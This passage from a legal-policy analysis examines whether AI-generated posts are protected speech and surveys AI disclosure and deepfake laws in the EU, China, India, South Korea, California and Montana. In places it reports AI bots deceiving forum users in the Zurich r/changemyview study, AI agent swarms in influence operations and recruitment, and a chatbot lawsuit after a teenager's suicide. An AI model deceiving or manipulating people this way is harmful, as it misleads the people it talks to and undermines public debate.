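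Salib thinks this confuses shaping a speaker with speaking. The designer of the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border guard in a totalitarian state, built the game to say something about totalitarianism. The makers of a language model want it to discuss nearly anything. OpenAI's GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which its engineers probably know nothing and have no message to convey. Salib compares an output that happens to match a developer's opinion to a stopped watch that shows the right time. A mother who teaches her child to be kind does not speak through the child either, even when the child says something kind about an aunt the mother dislikes.

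Barthold replies that a human choice anywhere along the chain is enough, provided the result is expressive. This standard seems too generous when applied to a single post but reasonable when applied to some laws. Sunstein describes rules that the Chinese government drafted in April 2023, which required generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". An American law of that kind would override developers' decisions about training and guardrails. A ban on the tenants' posts overrides no such decision, since the developer has probably never heard of the tenants' group. Most restrictions on public platforms resemble this ban, so the developer usually has little at stake unless it also runs the account or the platform.

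*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first cases to test the developer's position. A mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.ai after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its AI characters. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, but Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. Drawing on Barrett's concurrence, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let product liability and negligence claims proceed. But as Branum explains, she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output.

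The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. She had declined to call the output speech at an early stage of one case, but she did not rule that AI output is never speech. The case also concerned private conversations with a company's own product, not an outside account holder's attempt to reach the public. Barthold complains that Conway and some other judges have treated Barrett's tentative questions as conclusions.

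### The person who prompts or deploys it

Sunstein describes AI as the instrument of the person who uses it. If a resident asks a chatbot for a paragraph criticising the president and the government forbids her to use that paragraph, the government has restricted her freedom of expression, regardless of who composed the words.

Salib objects with an example. Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty writes one that mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't include. Nobody would say that Amber had made the mistake, because the haiku is Betty's speech. Salib thinks a chatbot's user is in Amber's position, because she asks for something new and does not know what she will get. But he adds that if Amber then walks down the street chanting the haiku, the chant is her own speech. The same goes for someone who asks a model for a political slogan, reviews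 it and posts it.

Even a leading critic of protection for AI output accepts that a person speaks when she reads a model's text and chooses to post it on a public platform. His theory would give governments more room to regulate what models produce, but it would not let them treat AI-generated posts as if nobody were speaking.

An agent that posts without review is harder to classify, because nobody has read or adopted its words. Branum imagines a campaign volunteer who told an agent weeks ago to promote a candidate and has not looked at it since. The volunteer's position differs from that of a campaign manager who lets canvassers improvise, because canvassers are people with speech rights and the agent has none. Sunstein doubts that a robot's creator speaks through it once it acts independently. He suggests that restricting Frankenstein's monster would probably not violate Dr Frankenstein's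 rights.

Others draw the line much earlier or much later. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a test of "speech certainty", which Columbia Journalism Review summarises as requiring speakers to know what they said when they said it. They argue that no output of an algorithm trained by gradient descent, the standard method of machine learning, can meet this test. Taken literally, the test would also exclude many systems that rank social media feeds, although the *Moody* majority treated curated feeds as expressive. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) thinks that the link between humans and current chatbots remains unbroken. He argues that courts should decide from the evidence when it breaks, for instance by asking whether human prompts meaningfully shaped the result.

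### The speaker threshold

Kate Crawford, who studies communication and technology, proposes a more detailed test in *Of Slop and Swarms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Before deciding how strictly to review a law, a court would ask whether there was a human speaker at all. She adapts two factors from the US Copyright Office, which has had to decide who, if anyone, is the author of an AI-generated work:

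- How much did a person contribute to the expression, and what kind of contribution was it?
- How predictably did the output follow from that contribution?

The copyright rule goes back to an 1882 photograph of Oscar Wilde. A printing company copied it without permission and argued that it had no human author, because a camera had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Wilde and chosen the costume and draperies. Someone who asks an AI model for a portrait of a writer in velvet contributes much less and cannot foresee what the model will draw.

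Crawford applies her test to four cases. The last column of the table shows the result if a court instead asked whether a person had adopted the words or images, as Amber adopted the haiku.

| Case | Crawford's result | Result under an adoption test |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist drafts an opinion piece, then uses AI to tighten the prose and suggest headlines | Passes | Passes |
| An artist runs hundreds of prompts, then selects and arranges the results | Only the selection and arrangement pass | The whole composition passes once the artist publishes it |
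| A campaign operative deploys a swarm of agents that write, post and refine thousands of messages | Fails | Fails, unless someone reads and approves the messages |
| A "pink-slime" site, which imitates local news for hidden political or commercial interests, publishes hundreds of AI-generated articles a day with nominal review | Presumed to fail, unless reviewers made meaningful editorial choices | Depends on whether anyone knowingly put each article forward |

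The news site shows how the presumption might work. An editor who approves 300 articles in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, about enough to skim the opening. If she instead chooses 20 of them and spends 24 minutes on each, she has a much stronger claim to exercising editorial judgement. Where a person's role is less clear, Crawford would presume in their favour once they showed through chat logs, prompts or drafts that they had made a meaningful contribution. Their opponents would then have to prove that the human role was a pretence or too remote. Crawford would reverse the presumption for output that appears faster than anyone could meaningfully oversee it.

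The campaign operative does not meet the threshold because she set only a general goal and could not predict any particular message. If she wrote ten messages herself and used the swarm only to post them from thousands of accounts, she would easily meet it, though the public would see just as many posts and the accounts might be just as deceptive. The threshold identifies a speaker but does not measure flooding or deception, so a rule aimed at either would have to target it directly.

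Copyright is also an awkward model for free speech. Anyone may still publish a picture that the Copyright Office refuses to register, but the government may be able to ban a picture that a court decides is not speech. A mistake about speech therefore does much more harm. Barthold also worries about judges measuring human choice. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and an editor who chose an article by tossing a coin would be hard to place on any scale of expressive contribution.

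Crawford's presumption answers part of this objection, since Pollock could easily show his contribution. Branum's more practical objection is that enforcing any such line across a platform requires telling human posts from machine posts, usually from the text alone. A tenant who complains about her landlord under a pseudonym might have to hand over her drafts or her identity to prove that she wrote the complaint. American courts have long treated such demands as a burden on speech. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required handbills to name their sponsors.

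Denying protection to machine text could also make these checks easier to defend. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for sexual material. It applied only intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors had no right to the material and that the burden on adults was incidental. Branum fears that a state could defend human verification in the same way, by arguing that machines have no right to post and that the burden on human users is incidental. This could weaken protection for everyone who posts.

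The threshold is easier to apply in an individual lawsuit, where a court can obtain the agent's logs and question the operative. It may also help with accounts that are openly AI-run. It would work badly as a test for every post on a large network.

### The audience

The residents who read the agent's posts may have the strongest constitutional claim against the city's ban. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues for protecting AI programs' speech partly because of their creators' rights, but likely more because of users' rights as listeners and speakers.

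Barthold traces the right to receive information through Supreme Court decisions. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), the Court overturned the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had gone door to door with leaflets, because each householder, not the town, should decide whether to accept them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that the right to read publications such as *Peking Review*, the magazine at issue in *Lamont*, also covers what a language model writes.

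Crawford objects that these cases all had human speakers. In her view, AI output recombines past human expression that people can generally find elsewhere, so restricting it does not necessarily deprive them of anyone's ideas. She also cites *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a general interest in hearing others is not enough to bring a lawsuit, so listeners would have to identify particular content they were prevented from receiving.

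Her point about finding the same ideas elsewhere is weaker than it looks, because a tenant who asks a chatbot to explain her lease in Vietnamese receives an explanation that did not exist until she asked. Sunstein's hypothetical law is a more serious difficulty. It would forbid AI to make negative statements about the president but allow positive ones. The law would keep criticism from human readers in order to protect the president, even if no human had written that criticism. Sunstein concludes that it would violate the readers' rights.

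He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), a case about a speaker who had no First Amendment rights of his own. American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa. The Court recognised that the academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but it still ruled for the government, which needed only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. The case is therefore better support for the claim that listeners have a right than for the claim that the right is strong. Sunstein attributes the outcome to the government's unusual power over borders, while Salib reads the law as giving listeners weaker protection than speakers. Barthold leaves the case off his list and calls it "a wash". Sunstein describes the right to hear from AI as an unanswered question.

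The right also depends on what the audience wants to hear. Lamont had chosen to receive his magazine. The users of r/changemyview had chosen to argue with people, and the community's rules banned undisclosed AI, but the Zurich researchers' bots deceived them. The users' interest as listeners would support requiring AI-run accounts to identify themselves. It gives less support to banning accounts that already identify themselves, since some people may want to read them.

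International human rights law explicitly protects listeners. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A state may restrict this freedom only by law and where necessary for certain aims, such as protecting the rights of others or public order. The covenant gives rights to people, so it does not protect the machine, but a resident who wants to read the agent's posts could invoke the right to "receive" information. European scholars face the same uncertainty about machine authorship. *Speech without a Speaker* (2025) separates the question of whether AI output counts as constitutionally protected speech from whether that would prevent lawmakers from regulating it. Even if the residents' right covers the posts, the city may be able to justify some restrictions.

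### Crowding out human speakers

Freedom of expression, which so far has mostly counted against restriction, might also support it. People have limited time to read, and if machines take up most of it, restricting machines might leave more room for human speakers. Salib raises this possibility when discussing AI rights. Under American law, the government may not equalise how much different speakers say, and he asks whether that principle can hold when AI systems can copy themselves at almost no cost and "crowd out human speech entirely".

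The mechanism is simple enough to put in numbers. Suppose each resident sees 50 posts about rent control a day, and people in the city write 100. Agents then add 900 more. If the network chose posts at random, a resident would see only 5 by people instead of 50:

human posts seen = posts shown × human share of all posts

50 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 5

Each human post would lose nine-tenths of its expected readers, even though nobody had removed any posts. But networks do not choose posts at random. If residents mostly see accounts they follow, the agents might take none of those 50 places. The agents might also take many of them because residents find the agents' posts more useful, which is harder to call a loss to free expression.

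A large volume of machine posts, such as Pangram's estimate for LinkedIn, therefore does not prove that human authors lost readers or stopped writing. The bans on Stack Exchange are more relevant, but the evidence is mixed. Questions rose on average, which might mean that people had more reason to take part, but activity fell in the communities that Stack Overflow dominates.

In the best example of crowding out, AI answers overwhelmed the volunteers who review posts on Stack Overflow, and human contributors had to compete with those answers for the attention of reviewers rather than readers. A public consultation could have the same problem if officials had to read every submission.

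An operator could test whether AI posts crowd out human posts in a feed by hiding the posts of declared AI-run accounts from a random group of users. If human posts gained readers in that group, the AI posts had been displacing them. Testing whether people also wrote more would take longer, and the operator would have to compare separate communities rather than individual users, because an author's readers may be in both groups.

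Even where crowding out occurs, readers can do some of the filtering themselves. They can mute an account, follow only people they know or switch on a setting that hides labelled AI posts. This resembles the householder's choice in *Martin v. Struthers*, and it restricts less than removal because people who want the posts can still see them. Such filtering works poorly when accounts hide that a machine runs them. It also does little for moderators, who have to look at a post before they can reject it.

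The argument helps platform operators, who may choose what kind of forum to run, more than it helps governments. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court repeated that the government cannot restrict some people's speech "in order to enhance the relative voice of others". Barthold uses this to reject attempts to balance public debate by law. Even if the agent is not among the people whose speech the principle protects, the group that deployed it may be, and so may the residents who want to read what it writes.

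A state would have a better chance with a rule that applied regardless of message or author. Sunstein explains that courts often uphold content-neutral restrictions if they are narrowly tailored to a significant interest and leave people ample other ways to communicate. A limit on how many comments any account could submit to a city consultation might qualify, if the city could show that the volume of comments had kept officials from reading what residents wrote. The tenants' group could still submit its case for rent control, and could use a model to write it.

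## What the law requires and what it forbids

Most laws on AI-generated content require disclosure but let platform operators decide whether to remove the content. They differ mainly in who must comply. The European Union places most of the duties on the companies that offer AI systems and the organisations that use them, while China and India also require platforms to look for unlabelled material. Several US states have tried to control election deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images or recordings of candidates. Federal judges have blocked such laws in California and, for one group of plaintiffs, in Montana.

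### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Three of the article's duties affect public platforms:

- Providers must design systems that converse directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
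- Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must put machine-readable marks in the output, so that software can recognise it.
- Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

The EU published amendments to the AI Act on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). These postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but barely changed Article 50. Only the marking duty has a grace period, and only for systems on the market before 2 August. Providers of those systems must comply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Nobody has to label content made before 2 August. Fines can reach €15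 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

An operator that only carries other people's posts has no duty under Article 50. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), platforms that merely transmit AI-generated content do not count as deployers. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but an operator does not breach the article if its software strips provenance data (the record of how a file was made, attached to the file or hidden in it) from every uploaded photograph. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

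An operator does have duties when it supplies the AI itself. For example, if it offers an image generator under its own name, it is the generator's provider and must mark the output.

Suppose the tenants' group that wants rent control is a registered association in Lisbon, and its agent answers residents who reply to its posts. The provider must design the agent to tell residents that it is an AI, and under the guidelines the agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. One prominent notice at the start of the exchange is usually enough. It isn't enough to call the agent an "assistant", which is too vague, or to put the disclosure in the terms of service, where residents could easily miss it.

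The group also publishes a realistic AI-generated picture of a collapsed staircase. It must label the picture even if no such staircase exists, because the Commission reads the Act's word "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. The duty applies whether or not the group meant to deceive anyone. A picture of a dragon would need no label. If the picture were an obviously satirical one of the mayor, the group would still have to disclose that AI generated it, but in a way that did not spoil the satire.

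Rent control is a matter of public interest, so the group must also label informative posts that its agent writes and publishes alone. It can omit the label if someone with relevant knowledge has checked the substance, including the facts, and not just the spelling, and a person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publication. An editor who approves hundreds of articles a day would struggle to meet this standard. The group also loses the exemption if an AI system substantially changes the text after the review.

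If a resident makes the same staircase picture in her spare time and posts it from her own account, she has no duty to label it. The Commission's examples of exempt use include deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity. Her image generator must still mark the file, but other users cannot see that mark. An operator that wants a visible label has to ask her to add one, or read the mark and add one itself.

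The duty to disclose that a system is an AI applies only to systems capable of a two-way exchange, so an agent that posts a quotation every morning and cannot answer replies seems to fall outside it.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) place further duties on very large platforms, which are those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections and freedom of expression, and take reasonable and proportionate measures against them. The measures listed in Article 35 include prominent markings on realistic but false images, audio and video. The European Commission points out that this covers fakes made with any tool, so a picture altered by hand counts too.

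The Commission describes these markings as something platforms may adopt, so an operator can choose another response to the same risk, but it must be able to justify that choice to regulators. An operator may ban AI-generated posts in the EU, but the DSA requires platforms of every size to state their restrictions in their terms and to enforce them with due regard for users' fundamental rights.

### China, India and South Korea

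China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, demand much more of platforms. AI services must add visible or audible labels to content that could confuse people, and must also record its origin in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. A platform then has to check each item and choose one of three labels:

| What the platform finds | Label it must add |
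|---|---|
| Metadata showing that AI generated the item | AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI generated it | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI generation | Suspected of being AI-generated |

The grading lets a platform admit uncertainty, but the last label can cast public suspicion on a photographer who used no AI, and a platform that leaves AI-generated content unlabelled risks breaking the law. The measures also let an AI service supply output without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a log of the request for at least six months, which gives the authorities a way to trace an unlabelled item to the person who requested it.

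India's amendments to its Information Technology Rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover synthetic audio and visual material that looks authentic and depicts people or events realistically, but not text alone or routine editing. Companies that offer tools for making such material must label it and embed a permanent identifier where feasible. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether their posts are synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label the posts that are.

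A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled material through can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. It therefore has a strong reason to label or remove doubtful items, because missing a fake could make it liable, while wrongly flagging a genuine item mostly harms the user. The same amendment cut the deadline for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three, which leaves little time to examine whether the order is justified.

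South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. Businesses that develop AI or offer services built on it must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and must label its output. The Act does not require people who only use such a service to label its output. The government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

South Korean election law goes further than any of these labelling rules by forbidding deepfake campaign videos, images and recordings in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labelled. American states have tried milder rules for the same period and had trouble defending them in court.

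### California's bot law

California's 2018 law on undisclosed bots is narrow. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Someone who lets an agent draft every post but approves each one could argue that their account is not a bot. The law applies only on sites and apps with at least ten million monthly visitors or users in the United States, and it expressly places no duty on platforms.

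The law also requires a deceptive purpose connected with a sale or an election. The Zurich researchers' bots on r/changemyview were deceptive by any ordinary standard, but they were selling nothing, and most arguments on that forum are unrelated to any particular vote. If the researchers had run the experiment from California, the law would probably not have applied to most of the bots' comments. It would not cover a bot that persuaded people to join a group either, unless the group wanted their money or votes.

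From 1 January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, requires social networks and other large platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect standard provenance data in uploaded files and let users see what it records. Platforms may not knowingly remove this data. The Act does not require them to determine whether a file without it came from an AI model, so this rule will not lead them to mislabel a photograph from an old camera as AI-generated.

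### Why judges distrust deepfake laws

American courts review a speech law more or less strictly depending on what triggers it. A city that bans loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is regulating noise, whatever the message. If it bans only election messages after 10 p.m., the rule is content-based, because a police officer has to listen to the message to know whether it is illegal. If it bans only criticism of the mayor, the rule is viewpoint-based, because the mayor's supporters may still broadcast all night. Courts are most suspicious of viewpoint-based rules, since they let a government handicap its critics.

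Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech based on its content or viewpoint. A state can easily show a compelling interest in fair elections. It has more trouble showing that its law is narrowly tailored, meaning that it addresses the harm without restricting much harmless speech, and explaining why candidates' replies, existing defamation law or a narrower ban would not be enough.

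Laws against deepfakes face these obstacles even though deepfakes are false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. States can still punish fraud and defamation, which require proof of more than a false statement. The Court has also said that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about how to vote, so a law against fake recordings that give the wrong polling date would be much easier to defend in court than a law against fake recordings of candidates.

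### The California rulings

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. California soon passed two laws affecting such videos. AB 2839 restricted people who distribute deceptive election material, and AB 2655 imposed duties on large platforms.

Kohls sued over AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, the day the governor signed it, according to the preliminary order in *Kohls v. Bonta*. California defended the law as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, with a safe harbour for parody and satire. But the safe harbour covered only parody and satire that carried a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez found that a disclaimer of the required size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In October 2024 he blocked nearly all of the law but left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures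 in audio-only material. In August 2025 he ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment.

AB 2655 matters more to platform operators. It would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Elon Musk's X Corp. was among the challengers. Mendez struck the law down under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

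Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. By Mendez's reasoning, a state cannot order a platform to take down its users' deepfakes, however carefully the state defines them, but the platform may choose to remove them. One district judge's ruling does not bind courts in other states, and Congress could change Section 230.

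### The Montana injunction

*Federal Judge Blocks Montana's AI Campaign Ad Law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that Montana's SB 25 forbids anyone from paying for or sponsoring a campaign deepfake of a candidate or party within 60 days of the start of voting if they know, or should know, that it is a deepfake. The law makes an exception if a clear disclosure states that AI has significantly edited the content and that it falsely appears authentic or truthful.

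Before Montana's June 2026 primary, a conservative political committee called Accountability in State Government mailed voters photographs of Republican candidates that it had altered with AI to add pride flags and pronoun badges. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices. He eventually concluded that the pictures were satire, which the law exempts, but the committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel, continued a lawsuit they had filed in May. They were planning more mailers, including one that showed a Democratic legislator picking a cowboy's pocket. Judge Susan Watters agreed that they still had reason to fear prosecution, because the commissioner had dismissed only the existing complaints.

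On 16 September 2026 Watters granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for plaintiffs likely to win. The main problem was the definition of a deepfake. As PJ Media's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026) quotes it, the law covered AI-generated depictions made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party or to "otherwise deceive a voter". A fake photograph of a candidate comforting flood victims and one of the same candidate stealing from them might deceive voters equally well, but the words about reputation applied only to the second. She wrote that the law treated "identically deceptive media differently based solely on whether its message is weaponized".

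Montana replied that "otherwise deceive a voter" could also cover flattering fakes. This did not persuade Watters because the reputation test remained in the definition. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reported that she also pointed to the exceptions for satire and parody. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found the law not tailored closely enough to it, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

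The legislature could easily delete the words about reputation. The exception for satire is harder to fix. It requires an official to decide whether depicting a candidate holding a pride flag is a joke or a lie, and that decision depends on the message. But removing the exception would force satirists to put disclaimers on their jokes. California tried a compromise that exempted satire if it carried a disclaimer, which failed partly because the required disclaimer was so large.

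Watters protected only the committee and Bartel. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held that the Judiciary Act of 1789 gives federal courts no power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who are not parties to a case. The Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that Montana had asked Watters to apply that limit. A different committee could therefore mail the same photographs and still face an investigation under a law that a judge has called presumptively unconstitutional. It could also sue, and would probably win before the same judge, but a small group may prefer not to use the photographs.

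The satire site The Babylon Bee, which had joined the challenge in California, sued New Mexico over its deepfake rules in August 2026. New Mexico's 2024 statute concerns AI-generated media, published without a person's consent, that show that person doing or saying something that never happened. It does not mention damage to reputation, so it avoids Montana's most obvious mistake. But candidates will readily consent to flattering fakes and refuse damaging ones, so the burden may still fall mostly on their critics. New Mexico can reasonably answer that courts do not usually call a neutral rule viewpoint-based merely because it affects one side more.

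### The dispute over compelled labels

Supporters of these laws say a label restricts very little. Janet Ellis, the state senator who sponsored Montana's law, told KTVQ (*Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*) that it did not prohibit anyone's material and "just requires disclosure". After the ruling, a spokesperson for the state's attorney general told Yellowstone Public Radio that "Montanans deserve to know when they're being deceived" by AI-manipulated media. In the case of the added pride flags, for example, many voters could not tell from the mailer whether the candidate had really held one, and a candidate's rebuttal may never reach everyone who received the mailer.

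Opponents answer that the government is still telling people what to say. American free speech law includes a right not to speak. Calvert (2026), in *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*, explains this as a right not to be forced to voice contested or disagreeable views or information. Matt Monforton, a lawyer for the Montana plaintiffs, told Lutey that the disclaimer was meant to leave candidates with too little to gain from using AI.

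Free speech organisations have made a broader case against compelled AI labels. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and TechFreedom (2026) supported the challengers in California's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. FIRE objects that an AI disclaimer is compelled speech even when it is accurate, and that it singles out one tool. A selectively cropped photograph can mislead voters just as badly, but an advertiser does not have to disclose the cropping.

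The labelling experiment discussed earlier partly tests Monforton's prediction. It found that telling readers an AI had written a policy message did not make the message less persuasive. If the same is true of campaign pictures, labels would harm advertisers less than Monforton fears, and they would also do little to protect voters. Under strict scrutiny, a state has trouble defending a burden on speech that does little good. But Montana's notice is much harsher than "made with AI". It requires an advertiser to tell voters that the advertisement falsely appears truthful, which would probably make the advertisement less persuasive.

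The wording also affects the legal test. Courts are more lenient towards compelled statements in commercial advertising when the statements are purely factual and uncontroversial, and the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers naming the sponsors of political advertisements in *Citizens United* (2010). A state might therefore be able to defend requiring a short notice that AI has altered a photograph, if the requirement applied equally to flattering and damaging pictures and the notice left the picture visible. The state might still lose, because the requirement would depend on the content of the advertisement.

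States face a similar obstacle when they require platforms to display a message. In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), a federal judge blocked part of a Colorado law that would have required social media companies to show minors notices about the effects of social media on their health. He thought that protecting children was a legitimate aim but that Colorado was likely to fail strict scrutiny because the law compelled companies to express the state's message. The case did not concern AI, and a platform would have a weaker objection to displaying a statement that a file's provenance data names an image generator, because such a statement is easier to verify and less contested than a claim about teenagers' health.

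None of these rulings restricts labels that a platform adopts voluntarily, and after *Moody* an American operator can claim constitutional protection for its own moderation. A platform may adopt Montana's rule word for word, including its provision on damaged reputations.

| Jurisdiction | Required disclosure | Who must make it | What the platform may decide for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | AI identity in conversations; machine-readable marks; visible labels on deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | Providers for identity and marks; deployers for visible labels | Whether to label personal users' posts, and whether to demote or ban lawful AI-generated content |
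| EU: DSA, platforms with at least 45 million users | No fixed label; marking deceptive media is one listed measure | The platform, if it chooses this measure | How to reduce the risks it finds, subject to regulators' review |
| China | Visible or audible labels and metadata | AI services, users and platforms | Little about labelling; it may add stricter rules |
| India | Labels on realistic synthetic audio and visuals | Companies offering AI tools; users by declaration; large platforms | How to treat AI-generated text and lawful, labelled material |
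| South Korea | Use of generative AI, and labels on its output | AI businesses | How to treat ordinary users' posts, outside the election rules |
| California: 2018 bot law | A bot's artificial identity, where hiding it would deceive people to win a sale or a vote | The person using the bot | Whether to admit, label or ban bots |
| California: AI Transparency Act, from 2027 | Provenance data already in uploaded files | Large platforms | Whether to restrict the files, and how to treat those without such data |
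| Montana: SB 25 | AI editing in candidate deepfakes near an election | Whoever pays for or sponsors the advertisement, except the plaintiffs while the injunction lasts | Whether to carry, label or refuse the advertisement |

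## Telling speech from organising and recruitment

Suppose the tenants' agent stops posting arguments for rent control and instead writes to one resident, Rosa, asking her to knock on doors in her building on Saturday. On Sunday it asks her how many neighbours answered. A platform operator might allow the arguments and forbid the requests, although both serve the same lawful cause. Asking Rosa is recruitment, which means getting a particular person to commit to a group, role, task or payment. If the agent signs up forty of her neighbours and divides the buildings among them, it is organising, which means coordinating the actions of several people or accounts towards a shared end over time.

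### Why treat a request differently from an argument

Organising leads people to act, and an action is harder to take back than an opinion. Most of the attitude change in the 2026 persuasion experiments faded within ten months, but a tenant who has paid $50 or signed a pledge to withhold rent has done something that lasts.

The Russian campaign of 2016 shows that an influence operation can organise people even when its speech has no detectable effect on their opinions. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content on the platform, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or voter turnout. Yet the chairman of the US Senate's intelligence committee described in 2017 how the agency had used Facebook pages in May 2016 to call two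 opposing demonstrations at the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and how people came to both. The crowds were small, but a few dozen angry people in opposing groups can do harm that an opinion survey would not detect.

Recruitment also targets individuals. When the agent posts an argument on a feed, a landlord can answer it and a neighbour can correct it, but nobody else sees its message to Rosa. She may also find it harder to refuse someone who knows her name and will write again than to scroll past a post. This reason for distinguishing recruitment from speech depends more on privacy and pressure than on tailoring, since tailoring political arguments to the recipient added little to their effect in the persuasion experiments.

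One agent can maintain thousands of these relationships at once. A human organiser who gives each volunteer 15 minutes a week can look after 160 people in a 40-hour week, so a campaign with 5,000 volunteers needs at least 32 organisers. Any of them can object to an instruction, resign or talk to a journalist. A campaign that hands all 5,000 volunteers to an agent loses those 32 potential objectors. This is the best reason for a special rule about AI, because human recruiters also get people to act and target individuals. A newsletter reaches thousands of people too, but a campaign can't use it to answer each reader's excuse or keep track of who promised to come.

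### What the courts have separated

American law also distinguishes expressing a view from getting someone to act on it, but mostly when the act is a crime. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a filmed rally that there might have to be "some revengeance taken". The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to incite or produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. This standard suits a speaker in front of a mob much better than an organiser, who usually wants people to act later.

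If a speaker proposes a particular crime, the government doesn't have to show that the crime is imminent. *United States v. Williams* (2008) upheld a federal law against offering or requesting child pornography. The Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect offers to engage in illegal transactions, and distinguished them from abstract advocacy of illegality, which is protected.

*United States v. Hansen* (2023) concerned a man who sold noncitizens a false promise that they could become US citizens by being adopted as adults. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing unlawful immigration, whose wording might seem to cover an ordinary argument that immigrants should stay. The Supreme Court upheld the law by reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or facilitate specific acts they know to be illegal.

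Coordination with a group can change how the law treats even peaceful speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to petition the United Nations and settle disputes through international law. The Court upheld a ban on this kind of support, partly because the help could free the group's resources for violence. The ban covered speech only if people coordinated it with the group or produced it under the group's direction, so they could still praise the group independently. The Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations.

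*NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) protects organisers. Alabama had demanded the names of the civil rights group's members in the state. Members whose names had previously become public had lost their jobs and faced threats. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that forcing the group to hand over its list would violate the members' freedom of association, and observed that people advocate their views more effectively in groups.

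Knocking on doors is legal, so a city that forbade the agent to ask Rosa to do it could not rely on *Brandenburg*, *Williams* or *Hansen*. *Humanitarian Law Project* concerns support for foreign terrorist organisations, so it would be little help against a tenants' group. The agent has no right of association, but Rosa and the group do, and a ban on using software to call their meetings would affect them. The cases therefore give a government little authority to restrict lawful organising, though a private operator may restrict it and can use the cases to describe the difference between advocacy and solicitation.

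### What platform rules already cover

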